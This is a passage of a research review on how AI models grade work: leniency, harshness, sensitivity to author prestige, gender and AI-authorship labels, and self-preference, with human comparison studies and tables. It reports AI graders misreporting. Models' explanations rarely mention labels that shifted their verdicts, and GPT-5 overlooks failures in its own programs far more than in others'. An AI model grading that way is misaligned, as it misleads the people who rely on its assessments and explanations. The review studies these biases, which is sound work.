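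| | Executives, one at a time | Executives, in fives | Applications, one at a time | Applications, in fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (correct average: 3) | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Share in the bottom fifth | 0.2% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 18.6% |
| Average distance from intended quality | – | – | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Rating in groups spread the ratings out in both studies, but it had opposite effects on the average. The chief executives' average rose because the model used the top two ratings more and still rarely used the bottom two. The applications' average fell towards the correct level, and the ratings became more accurate. Groups of five improved accuracy on both scales, while groups of three improved it only on the scale with verbal labels, and by less. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that comparison corrects whichever fault is greater, which was crowding in the middle for the executives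 and inflation for the applications. Two studies are too few to establish this. The studies also differed in that the applications contained all the evidence the grader needed, whereas a list of five executives' names added no information about their performance.

GPT-5-mini readily gave the bottom rating when it had good information. In a third study, it rated people on a typing task using a sample of each person's scores and the average and spread of everyone's scores. It placed 22.3% of them in the bottom fifth, and telling it that a rating would set someone's bonus made no difference. This supports the prediction that model graders are more generous where standards are vague, although this study gave the model better evidence about each person as well as a clearer standard.

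### Judging search results

People who build search engines increasingly use models to judge how relevant each result is to a query. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four small open models with trained human assessors on two standard collections of queries and passages. On a scale from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), the models rated 45% to 67% of the passages higher than the assessors did, and 5% to 12% lower. Some of this imbalance comes from the scale, since a model can't underrate a passage that deserves a 0. Still, the models' average ratings were about 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than the assessors'.

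The models often rated irrelevant passages as slightly or moderately relevant, but rarely as perfectly relevant. They were just as confident when wrong as when right, so their confidence couldn't be used to identify inflated ratings.

A second test by Yu and colleagues helps explain the inflation. They showed the models two passages of different quality and asked which was more relevant, then asked again with the order reversed. In 24% to 45% of cases, the answer changed with the order, which suggests that the models couldn't tell the passages apart. This happened even when one passage was among the best available and the other was irrelevant. When the answer stayed the same, it was right at least 85% of the time, so the models seldom chose the worse passage consistently.

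### Reviewing scientific papers

Studies of AI peer review often use papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference that publishes its reviews and decisions. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review the same versions of 50 ICLR 2026 papers that human reviewers had read. The human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 from GPT-5 and 7.9 from both Llama 4 and Qwen3.

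GPT-5 was lenient but still informative. It scored accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones, compared with a 1.53-point gap in the human scores. It gave the rejected papers an average of 6.4, above the 5.2 that humans gave the accepted ones. Llama 4 and Qwen3 gave nearly every paper about 8, whether the conference accepted it or not. Their scores varied so little that subtracting a fixed amount would not have made them useful.

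Other models are closer to human reviewers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. The conference had rejected a third of the papers, accepted a third as posters, and accepted a third as talks, which is a greater distinction. The table gives the median scores.

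| Decision | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Talk | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 didn't differ significantly from the human reviewers on rejected papers or posters, but were harsher on the talks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more generous in all three groups. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found an even wider split when several models reviewed the same 150 papers. Three Gemini models each recommended at least a "weak accept" for 80% or more of the papers, while Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet did so for 7% to 17%. An AI reviewer's recommendation could therefore depend more on the choice of model than on the paper.

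These experiments probably overstate the effect of AI reviews on real conferences. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), ICLR 2026 reviews gave an average score of 4.43 if they were almost entirely AI-written and 4.13 if people wrote them. That gap of 0.3 is far smaller than the 2.5 for GPT-5 in the experiment by Fichtl and colleagues, perhaps because people who submit an AI-written review may choose the score themselves, or lower it to avoid standing out. As in the experiments, though, the scores in fully AI-written reviews hardly rose with paper quality. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found this by sorting ICLR papers by the score that one human reviewer had given. The scores in AI-written reviews were also higher than other human reviewers' scores at every level.

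### Marking school essays

The strongest evidence against general leniency comes from Sunkavalli, who found a gap of 219 points out of 1000 between the most generous and the harshest model on Brazilian essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. This matters because a researcher who compares 12 graders in many ways will find some large differences by chance.

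The 12 models came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. They marked the 977 Brazilian practice essays, plus 1,400 English essays from four tasks in a 2012 marking competition. For the Brazilian essays, each model received the official marking guide and gave between 0 and 200 points for each of five skills. The models had to answer very briefly, so they couldn't explain their reasoning before choosing a mark. Doing so might have changed how severely they marked.

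Llama 3.3 70B was the only model more generous than the human markers of the Brazilian essays. The other 11 were harsher, though Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was only 23 points below the human average. Five of the six harshest models were from Anthropic, and the other was Amazon's Nova Lite, at 148 points below. Harshness also varied within companies, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only 56 points below and successive versions of one model differed by as much as 133 points.

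The English essays provide a better test because they have two independent sets of human marks, whose averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale. All 11 models that marked them were harsher than the human average, by 12% of the scale (Nova 2 Lite) to 31% (Claude Haiku 4.5). Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that marked the Brazilian essays generously, was 19% below the human average on the English ones. For one task, Sunkavalli also calculated how often a grader would fail an essay that a trained human had passed, if the pass mark were 4 out of 6. The median model did so for 66% of all the essays, and a second trained human did so for 4%.

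Severity also depended on how Sunkavalli asked for the mark. When the models gave the Brazilian essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones, some became harsher and others more generous, by up to roughly 140 points. Rewording the English marking guide considerably changed how the models ranked from harshest to most generous, but rewording the Portuguese one changed the ranking little. So it is a mistake to call a model a harsh or generous grader in general. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* found Claude models strict on papers, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.7 as fairly permissive when checking coding agents' work, sometimes overlooking missing steps.

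A model that grades more harshly than a person may also be more accurate. In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025), Claude and Gemini gave most students on a university course lower marks than the human grader did. A comparison of the errors each grader recorded on each question showed that this was mainly because the human had missed real mistakes.

### Why do model graders pass bad work?

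A grader that misses a mistake won't lower the mark for it, so its grades will look generous because of poor detection rather than lenient standards. Poor detection explains much of the evidence on checking work. Whether a comment on a program is valid, for example, depends on what the program does when it runs, which is hard to tell from reading the code. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that model graders give too much credit for clear structure and sensible names in code, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs.

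Detection could also explain some of the harshness. A model easily finds an essay's spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences, which a tired human marker may miss or choose to ignore. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study by Mathew and colleagues in which models took marks off for minor errors that human graders discounted. If detection is the explanation, model graders should be harsh when faults are on the surface and lenient when they are hidden. No study here tests that directly, but one could by planting both kinds of fault in the same pieces of work.

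Some graders notice faults but give them too little weight in their marks, so poor detection can't explain all of the leniency. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's reviews raised a median of 36 concerns per paper, compared with 11 in the human reviews. GPT-5's reviews covered 46% of the concerns the study classed as essential, yet their average score was still 6.8. In one case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the grader correctly described code that destroyed information about errors, but called it a safety feature.

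Rilke and Sliwka suggest that this generosity comes from the text that models learn from. People mostly write positively about business leaders and about each other's performance, so a model with little specific evidence may fall back on that tone. This fits the contrast between the chief executives and the typing task, where GPT-5-mini had real scores to use. But it doesn't easily explain why Sunkavalli's models graded the same essays so differently, since companies train their models on much of the same public text.

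Later training on people's judgments differs more between companies, so it is a better candidate. Developers build a reward system that predicts which answers people prefer, then train the model to score well on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how this can increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. If agreeable answers are over-represented among the original model's high-reward answers, training makes them more common. However, the proof concerns agreement with a view the user has expressed, and a model grading a file of essays has no such view to agree with. The explanation also fits poorly with Sunkavalli's models, nearly all of which were harsh even though developers had trained them as helpful assistants.

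Signal detection theory, a model from psychology, can separate poor detection from a generous standard, a distinction that matters in practice. Suppose each comment on a program gives the grader an impression of quality. The impressions from valid comments form a bell curve, and those from invalid comments form a second curve of the same width but with a lower centre. The grader passes every comment above some threshold. The distance between the two centres measures how well the grader tells valid comments from invalid ones, and the position of the threshold measures how lenient it is.

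For a grader that passes 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, the centres are 1.08 standard deviations apart. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest grader in the study by Jain and colleagues, they are 1.07 apart. By this measure, Gemini was no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones, and it caught more invalid ones only because its threshold was higher.

Raising the threshold therefore makes up for poor detection only by wrongly failing many more valid comments. On the roughly 6,000 comments that the experts labelled, a grader that passes 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones would catch about 113 of the 453 invalid comments and wrongly fail about 220 valid ones. Moving its threshold halfway between the two centres would catch about 320 invalid comments but wrongly fail about 1,600 valid ones.

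## Does knowing who wrote the work change the grade?

The second of the eight predictions was that the same work would score higher under a prestigious name than under no name. This is hard to test on people because authors can't normally submit one paper to several journals at once. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments are therefore few, often limited to one journal or conference, and sometimes contradictory. Model graders are much easier to test, but the human experiments suggest what to look for and how a study can go wrong.

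### Human graders

In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote a paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared the two methods at a conference on web search and data mining. The researchers split the reviewers at random into two groups and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. All the reviewers read copies without names, but the reviewing system showed one group the authors' names and institutions.

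Seeing the authors' names did not make reviewers more generous overall. On a scale from −6 to 6, the average score was −2.07 with names and −1.90 without, a difference that could easily be chance. But it did change which papers the reviewers favoured, a pattern called differential leniency. Tomkins and colleagues used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of each paper's quality, then estimated how the authors' identity changed the odds of a favourable review. The odds were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 times for one from a top university, and 2.10 times for one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A factor of 2.10 would raise a 25% chance of a favourable review to 41%.

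The design may exaggerate these effects. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to read, and those who could see names bid more often for papers from top institutions, so they may have been keener on those papers before reading them. The blind scores are also a poor measure of quality, since the scores two blind reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors' papers were better than their blind scores, reviewers who saw the names might have rated them higher for their content alone.

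*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided both problems by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. A finance journal's editor invited 3,299 researchers to review it. Some received an invitation that named no author, then a manuscript that carried Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. The table shows what the 313 reviewers in these three groups recommended.

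| Author shown | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

Smith's name cut rejections by more than half, and Inoua's raised them by 17 percentage points. A name can therefore lower a grade as well as raise it. In another group, the invitation named Inoua, and the researchers who agreed to review were more lenient, which offset part of the penalty. The experiment used only one paper and one exceptionally famous author. About half of the blind reviewers rejected the paper, so it was borderline, and a name can have the most effect when reviewers could go either way.

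Other studies found less evidence of bias, including *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment by Rebecca Blank in which an economics journal randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. The type of review made no significant difference to authors at the top or bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were.

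An older experiment by Peters and Ceci is harder to interpret. They sent 12 published papers back to the journals that had published them, under invented names from obscure institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names, so the rejections may partly reflect inconsistent reviewing. When a machine learning conference sent some papers to two committees, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers that the first had accepted.

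In schools, the best evidence comes from places where the same students receive both blind and non-blind marks. Lavy (2008), in *Do gender stereotypes reduce girls' or boys' human capital outcomes?*, used Israel's school-leaving exams. Students first take a school exam, which their own teacher marks. One to three weeks later, they take a state exam with the same format and questions from the same bank, which external examiners mark without knowing the student's name or gender. In all nine subjects, boys did worse relative to girls when their own teacher did the marking, although Lavy had expected teachers to favour boys. The gap was between 0.05 and 0.25 standard deviations.

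Teachers know much more about their students than their names, including how they behave in class, but experiments can isolate the effect of a single fact. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 20 such studies, with 1,935 graders in total. The graders learned something irrelevant about a student, such as ethnic background, physical unattractiveness or poor earlier work. On average, this lowered grades by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a piece of work from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. No kind of information had a significantly larger effect than the others.

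### Prestigious universities and impressive CVs

A model keeps no memory between separate requests, so researchers can give it the same paper thousands of times under different names. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assess ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading American science journal, as a journal editor and as a specialist reviewer. They put 40 invented names on each paper and paired each name in turn with Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states. The model had correctly identified who had written six of the papers, so the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

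Showing the reviewer an author's name and university reduced its recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rejection rate of 6.7%. Quality scores rose by about 1%, and the editor's rejections hardly changed. The exact size of the fall in recommendations to reject is uncertain because only 500 reviews were done without names, and 1.7% of 500 is eight or nine reviews.

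The comparison between universities uses 80,000 responses for each measure. The editor scored papers from the less prestigious universities 1.0% lower, while the reviewer scored them 0.6% lower and rejected them 0.5 percentage points more often. The editor's lower scores appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and remained significant after Howell and colleagues corrected for the large number of tests. The difference in rejections was only just significant before correction.

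Naming an author helped more than a less prestigious university hurt, so by these estimates a paper by a named author at such a university did slightly better than an anonymous one. In the Nobel experiment, the paper did worse under Inoua's name than with no name. The effects here are also tiny compared with those in that experiment. But Howell and colleagues used papers that a leading journal had already published, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for weaker submissions. None of these studies gave the same papers to both people and models, so it is unclear whether people or models are more sensitive to prestige.

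In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on a more ordinary set of papers, 252 ICLR submissions, half of them rejected. They compared each paper's ratings when it was attributed to eight highly ranked universities with its ratings when it was attributed to eight lower-ranked ones. Most comparisons were ties. On accepted papers, GPT-4o mini gave the highly ranked university the better rating in 15.3% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 6.2%. The models differed in how often their ratings changed, but all nine favoured the highly ranked universities.

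These small differences can change decisions. One model, QwQ 32B, moved 21.4% of the rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when they came from a highly ranked university, compared with 17.5% when they came from a lower-ranked one. It moved 3.2% of the accepted papers below the threshold when they came from the highly ranked university and 7.9% when they came from the lower-ranked one.

Ties can also hide a preference. A model assigns a probability to each possible rating and reports the most likely one. If it gives a 6 a probability of 60% and a 7 a probability of 40%, it will still report a 6 when a famous university raises the probability of a 7 to 45%. But the probability-weighted average rises from 6.40 to 6.45. By this average, Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons on accepted papers, while its reported ratings did so in only 4.3%. Because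 a difference of 0.01 counts as a win, this result shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a large one.

The author's record also mattered. Macharla Vasu and colleagues described the author as having either 100 publications at leading venues or none. The well-published author received the higher rating in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model, and the reverse was rare.

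In Sajeva and Merialdo's *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (2026), four models scored 500 abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, then scored them again with an invented CV for the author. In a separate test, they scored 1,000 abstracts with and without a famous researcher's name. Weak CVs seemed to lower scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them. For example, weak CVs changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores, but strong ones had no significant effect.

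This asymmetry may come from the choice of abstracts. Many already had top scores, so Sajeva and Merialdo measured the effect of strong CVs and famous names on roughly the tenth of abstracts with the lowest original scores, and the effect of weak CVs on the tenth with the highest. Any change to a prompt can alter scores for reasons unrelated to its meaning. When scores shift this way, unusually low ones tend to rise and unusually high ones tend to fall, and a score of 5, the maximum, can't rise. Comparing strong and weak CVs on the same abstracts would have been a fairer test.

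### Labels for experts, people and machines

Model graders often compare two texts instead of scoring one. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), six models chose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text came with a sentence giving it an invented label, such as "written by a human author" or "generated by a large language model". The researchers then swapped the labels and asked the models to choose again.

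They measured the verdict shift rate, which is the change in how often a model chose the first text when the labels were swapped. If a model chose the first story in 60 of the 100 pairs when it was labeled "human" and the other "AI", and in 44 after the swap, the shift would be 16 percentage points. They also measured the cue acknowledgment rate, which is the share of the model's written explanations that mention the label. The table shows both rates for the stories, with the acknowledgment rate in brackets.

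| Grader | Human over AI | Educated over uneducated author | Written in 2025 over 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) | 16 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) | 9 (1%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) | 31 (0%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) | 29 (5%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) | 71 (0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) | 14 (0%) |

Marioriyad and colleagues rank the source labels, from most to least favored, as expert, human, AI, and unknown. The preference for human over AI is the best supported, because it appeared in all six models. The AI label beat the unknown label by only 2 to 4 points in the two models with published figures. The expert label's position depends on GPT-4o's judgments of factual answers, where "expert" beat "unknown" by 18 points, compared with 7 for "human". Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani found the same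 order with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *The Silent Judge*, an earlier version of the study.

The models never mentioned the source label in more than 2% of their explanations. This doesn't necessarily mean the explanations are misleading, because if a label changes only a few verdicts, a grader that mentions it whenever it matters will still mention it rarely.

If a grader's explanations are honest, its acknowledgment rate should be at least half the shift. When swapping the labels changes a verdict, at least one of the two verdicts must differ from what the model would have given without labels, and an honest grader would mention the label in at least that explanation. For Gemma's preference for human stories, the minimum is 22.5% (half of 45%), but the actual rate was 1.5%. For Claude 3 Haiku's preference for recent stories, the minimum is 35.5%, and the actual rate was zero.

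The format of the test may have contributed to this. The models had to give their verdict before the reason, keep the reason brief, and consider qualities such as correctness and clarity. An explanation written after a verdict may not show how the model reached it.

A label can also appear in an explanation without having much effect on the grade. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's explanations about factual answers, yet swapping the ethnic labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. The influence is sometimes explicit in longer reviews. One collected by Macharla Vasu and colleagues included the remark "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign", referring to Carnegie Mellon University. But someone who checked for bias only by reading explanations would miss most of it. Repeating the grading with the label removed or swapped is a much more reliable check.

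### Why gender labels had little effect

Labels giving the author's gender hardly changed the verdicts in the study by Marioriyad and colleagues. The shifts ranged from 6 points in favour of women to 4 in favour of men, with no consistent direction. None of the explanations for the verdicts mentioned gender. Each test used only 100 pairs, so shifts this small could easily be chance, but the study could also have missed a small bias.

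Howell and colleagues had enough data to detect one. The editor scored papers by women 0.2% lower than papers by men, while the difference between the two kinds of university was 1.0%. Gender made no significant difference to rejections. Both studies therefore found that gender alone has little effect, and the larger one also found that prestige has more.

The gap in rejections between women and men, however, was 1.6 points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, and this difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A study that varies only gender can't detect whether the gap changes with prestige.

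A model can have learned gender stereotypes even if gender has little effect on its grades. Howell and colleagues asked another OpenAI model to write CVs for the same invented authors. It gave tenure, a permanent academic post, to 54.6% of the men but only 31.1% of the women. The true American figures are 53.7% and 40.8%. Howell and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid bias by gender and race but not by institution. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that some models favoured men and others favoured women, which fits the idea that gender bias depends on each developer's training.

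### Nationality and AI authorship

A label can also change the beliefs a model attributes to the author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements that the same models had written on 24 subjects, including lockdowns, healthcare and Taiwan. Each model rated every statement without a source and under each of nine labels, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

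All four models agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to "a person from China". Agreement fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning was that someone from China should support the Chinese government's position that Taiwan is part of China.

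Other labels had similar effects. Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded healthcare 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to an American, because the statement didn't match the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people and slightly less with those attributed to Americans. Germani and Spitale therefore suggest that the models' ratings depend partly on whether a statement matches the views expected of its author, and doubt that the models are simply hostile to Chinese people.

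These ratings measure agreement rather than quality. A teacher can give a high mark to an essay that reaches the wrong conclusion, and a model might do the same if asked to grade it. The results apply more directly to models that moderate opinions online or assess political arguments.

Leaving aside labels that named the grader itself as the author, three of the four models agreed slightly less with statements attributed to an AI than with those attributed to a person. In the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Spitale calls this "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which is a strong description of a very small effect. Compared with no label, the AI label lowered agreement by 0.3 to 0.9 points in those three models, and the "a person" label also lowered it slightly. Both labels raised o3-mini's agreement by about 0.6 points.

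In the study by Marioriyad and colleagues, models preferred human over AI stories by 7 to 45 points. The difference in method probably explains much of the gap between this result and Germani and Spitale's. When models had to choose between two similar texts, a slight preference could determine the choice. Germani and Spitale's models rated one statement at a time, usually above 90%, so the same slight preference would barely change the average. The effect of a label therefore depends on whether the grader scores texts separately or chooses between them.

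### Is prestige a favour or a piece of evidence?

A prestigious name might raise a grade because the grader treats some people more kindly than others, or because the grader uses the name as evidence of quality. Nobody can judge a paper perfectly from reading it, so if famous authors usually write better papers, their names contain useful information.

Statistics provides a rule for combining the two kinds of information. In a simple model, the most accurate estimate of a paper's quality is

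estimate = w × impression from reading + (1 − w) × average quality of papers by such authors

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and measures how reliable the impression is. It equals the correlation between two independent reviewers of the same papers, which was 0.38 for the blind reviewers in the experiment by Tomkins and colleagues. Suppose famous authors' papers are half a standard deviation better than average. With w at 0.38, a famous name should raise the estimate by 0.62 × 0.5, or 0.31 standard deviations. With w at 0.9, the work itself gives clearer evidence, so the name should raise the estimate by only 0.05 standard deviations.

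The rule also lowers the grades of authors from groups whose work is below average. So both explanations can account for labels that lower grades, and neither implies that average grades will rise when graders see names.

Howell and colleagues argue that their result must be bias, because the papers were identical and the university gave no information about their quality. But randomly assigning universities shows only that the name changed the grade, not why. The model had no information that the assignment was random, so if a paper's quality was unclear, it could have used the university as evidence.

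Reviewers in the Nobel experiment were anonymous, so they couldn't win Smith's favour with a generous report, and few could have known him personally. Huber and colleagues think reviewers assumed a famous author's work was good. Pleasing an author would bring even less benefit to a model that answers one isolated request, but the model could still reproduce the deference in the human writing it was trained on.

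Reviewers in the Nobel experiment also seem to have relied on the author's name more than was sensible. They answered six specific questions about the paper, including whether its organisation and its figures and tables were appropriate, and their answers to all six were more favourable when Smith was named as the author. Reviewers could see the organisation, figures and tables for themselves, so the author's reputation should have mattered little. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a good general impression improves every specific judgment.

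Lavy also tested whether teachers marked boys down because boys usually do worse. If so, the gap should have disappeared or reversed in schools where boys did better than girls, but it remained almost the same. The size of the gap also varied with the teacher's age, gender and experience. Both findings suggest that the gap was caused by something about the teachers rather than by a reasonable inference from past results.

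No experiment here applies such a test to model graders, but some results are hard to explain as a careful use of evidence. Labels shifted verdicts on stories by an average of about 23 points, only slightly more than the shift of about 18 points for factual answers. The education label shifted Qwen3's verdicts on stories by 74 points, which would be reasonable only if reading two complete stories gave the model very little idea which was better.

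Researchers could directly test whether a grader uses prestige only as evidence of quality or favours prestigious authors by telling it that they had assigned the author labels at random. If it used prestige only as evidence, it should then ignore the labels. A second test would use real authors and compare grades given with and without their names against a large set of trusted blind grades. If the grades were more accurate with the names, the grader would be using them as evidence.

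Even when a model draws accurate conclusions from a name, doing so can cause problems. If the model raises a candidate's grade because of their CV, and a hiring committee then reads the grade alongside the CV, the committee will count the same achievements twice.

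## Does a model grade its own work more kindly?

People tend to rate their own job performance higher than their supervisors do. *Self-other agreement in job performance ratings* (Heidemeier and Moser, 2009) pooled earlier studies that had collected both kinds of rating. In Western samples, which included about 35,000 people, self-ratings averaged 0.32 standard deviations higher. An average self-rating would therefore sit at about the 63rd percentile of the supervisors' ratings. Across all samples, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.22, so employees and supervisors also disagreed widely about who was doing well. Supervisors see only part of what an employee does, so their ratings were not necessarily right.

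The third of the eight predictions was that model graders would also grade their own work more leniently. This covers two effects that need separate tests. Self-preference is a tendency to score one's own output above equally good output from others, and it can occur even when the output has no author label. Self-attribution bias is a tendency to grade the same work more leniently when a label or the layout of a conversation presents it as the grader's own.

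### What can be mistaken for self-preference

A model that prefers its own answer may have written the best one. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other models also ranked its answers highest overall.

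To remove the effect of quality, Ansari and colleagues compared different graders' rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average place from the other seven graders − place from the answer's own author

On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other graders did. The table shows four of the eight models. The places in the first two columns are calculated from the published average ranks and win rates, and the last column makes the same comparison with scores out of 5.

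| Grader | Its answers' place, by others | By itself | Self-preference in places | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other graders did but ranked them much higher, presumably because it scores everything harshly. A harsh grader can therefore still be more lenient towards its own work than towards others'. Claude Opus 5 could raise its own answers by only about one place in the ranking and raised them by nearly that much, so its figure may understate its preference for its own work.

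This measure doesn't show whether a model ranks its own answers highly because they are its own or because they meet its standard for a good answer. A model whose standard includes listing every side effect will write answers that do this, and will rank any such answer highly, whoever wrote it. The measure also doesn't show which grader was right, because doctors had not finished their own blind review of the answers.

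Poor grading can also look like favouritism. Researchers often look for self-preference on questions that the grader answered wrongly, where it has no good reason to choose its own answer. But a model that got a question wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer, and so may choose a wrong one whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects. It had a grader choose between its own wrong answer and another model's right one, then replaced the grader's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question. It counts as self-preference only the difference between how often the grader chose its own wrong answer and how often it chose the third model's.

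On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of being better than the right ones. It gave other models' wrong answers a 35.2% chance, so almost all of its apparent self-preference was poor grading. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 65.4% and 42.1%, so a substantial preference remained. Roytburg and colleagues found that this comparison removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference across all the tasks and models they tested. However, most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones tended to keep more of their self-preference.

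A stronger model showed a much larger gap. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models write programs for 177 coding problems, then judge whether each program would pass each of a set of tests. Running the programs showed which judgments were correct. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, wrongly passed its own programs on 38% of the tests they failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs from unrelated companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a smaller gap, 30% compared with 17%, and Qwen3 235B had none.

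GPT-5 rarely fails a test, and its failures are usually subtle. About 65% of them were in programs that the 12 graders often misjudged, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B, a small and much weaker model. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by difficulty and compared those within each group. Before this adjustment, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own work, and in most of the groups it was still 7 to 15 times as likely. On tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was about five times as likely to pass its own program as to pass Claude's.

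These controls leave one innocent explanation. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem when writing a program, it will probably misunderstand it again when grading, and the program will look correct. Claude's program may fail the same test for a reason GPT-5 can see. GPT-5 also overlooked about 22% of failures by GPT-oss-120B, which is consistent with this explanation because GPT-oss-120B is another OpenAI model and may share GPT-5's misunderstandings as well as its style. Roytburg and colleagues tested this explanation on their older models by using only answers that were wrong in the same way as the grader's, and their results held.

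Pombal and colleagues also asked nine of the models they tested to guess which programs were their own. When these models recognised their own programs, they overlooked more failures in them than in unrelated ones, but they overlooked fewer when they didn't recognise them. Recognition may cause the bias, though a model could also guess that a program is its own because it looks correct.

### Grading work that has no writing style

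Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models choose from the same list of 200 sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model picked 20 as the most useful for a single story, and repeated this 30 times. All ten models then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

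Every selection used the same prepared sentences, so the wording couldn't reveal which model had made it. But the choices still allowed a simple classifier to match half of the selections to the right model, when guessing would have matched a tenth.

Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other grader liked its selections too. Chae and colleagues separated these influences with a regression:

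score = baseline + b × own work + severity of the grader + quality of the selecting model + quality of this selection

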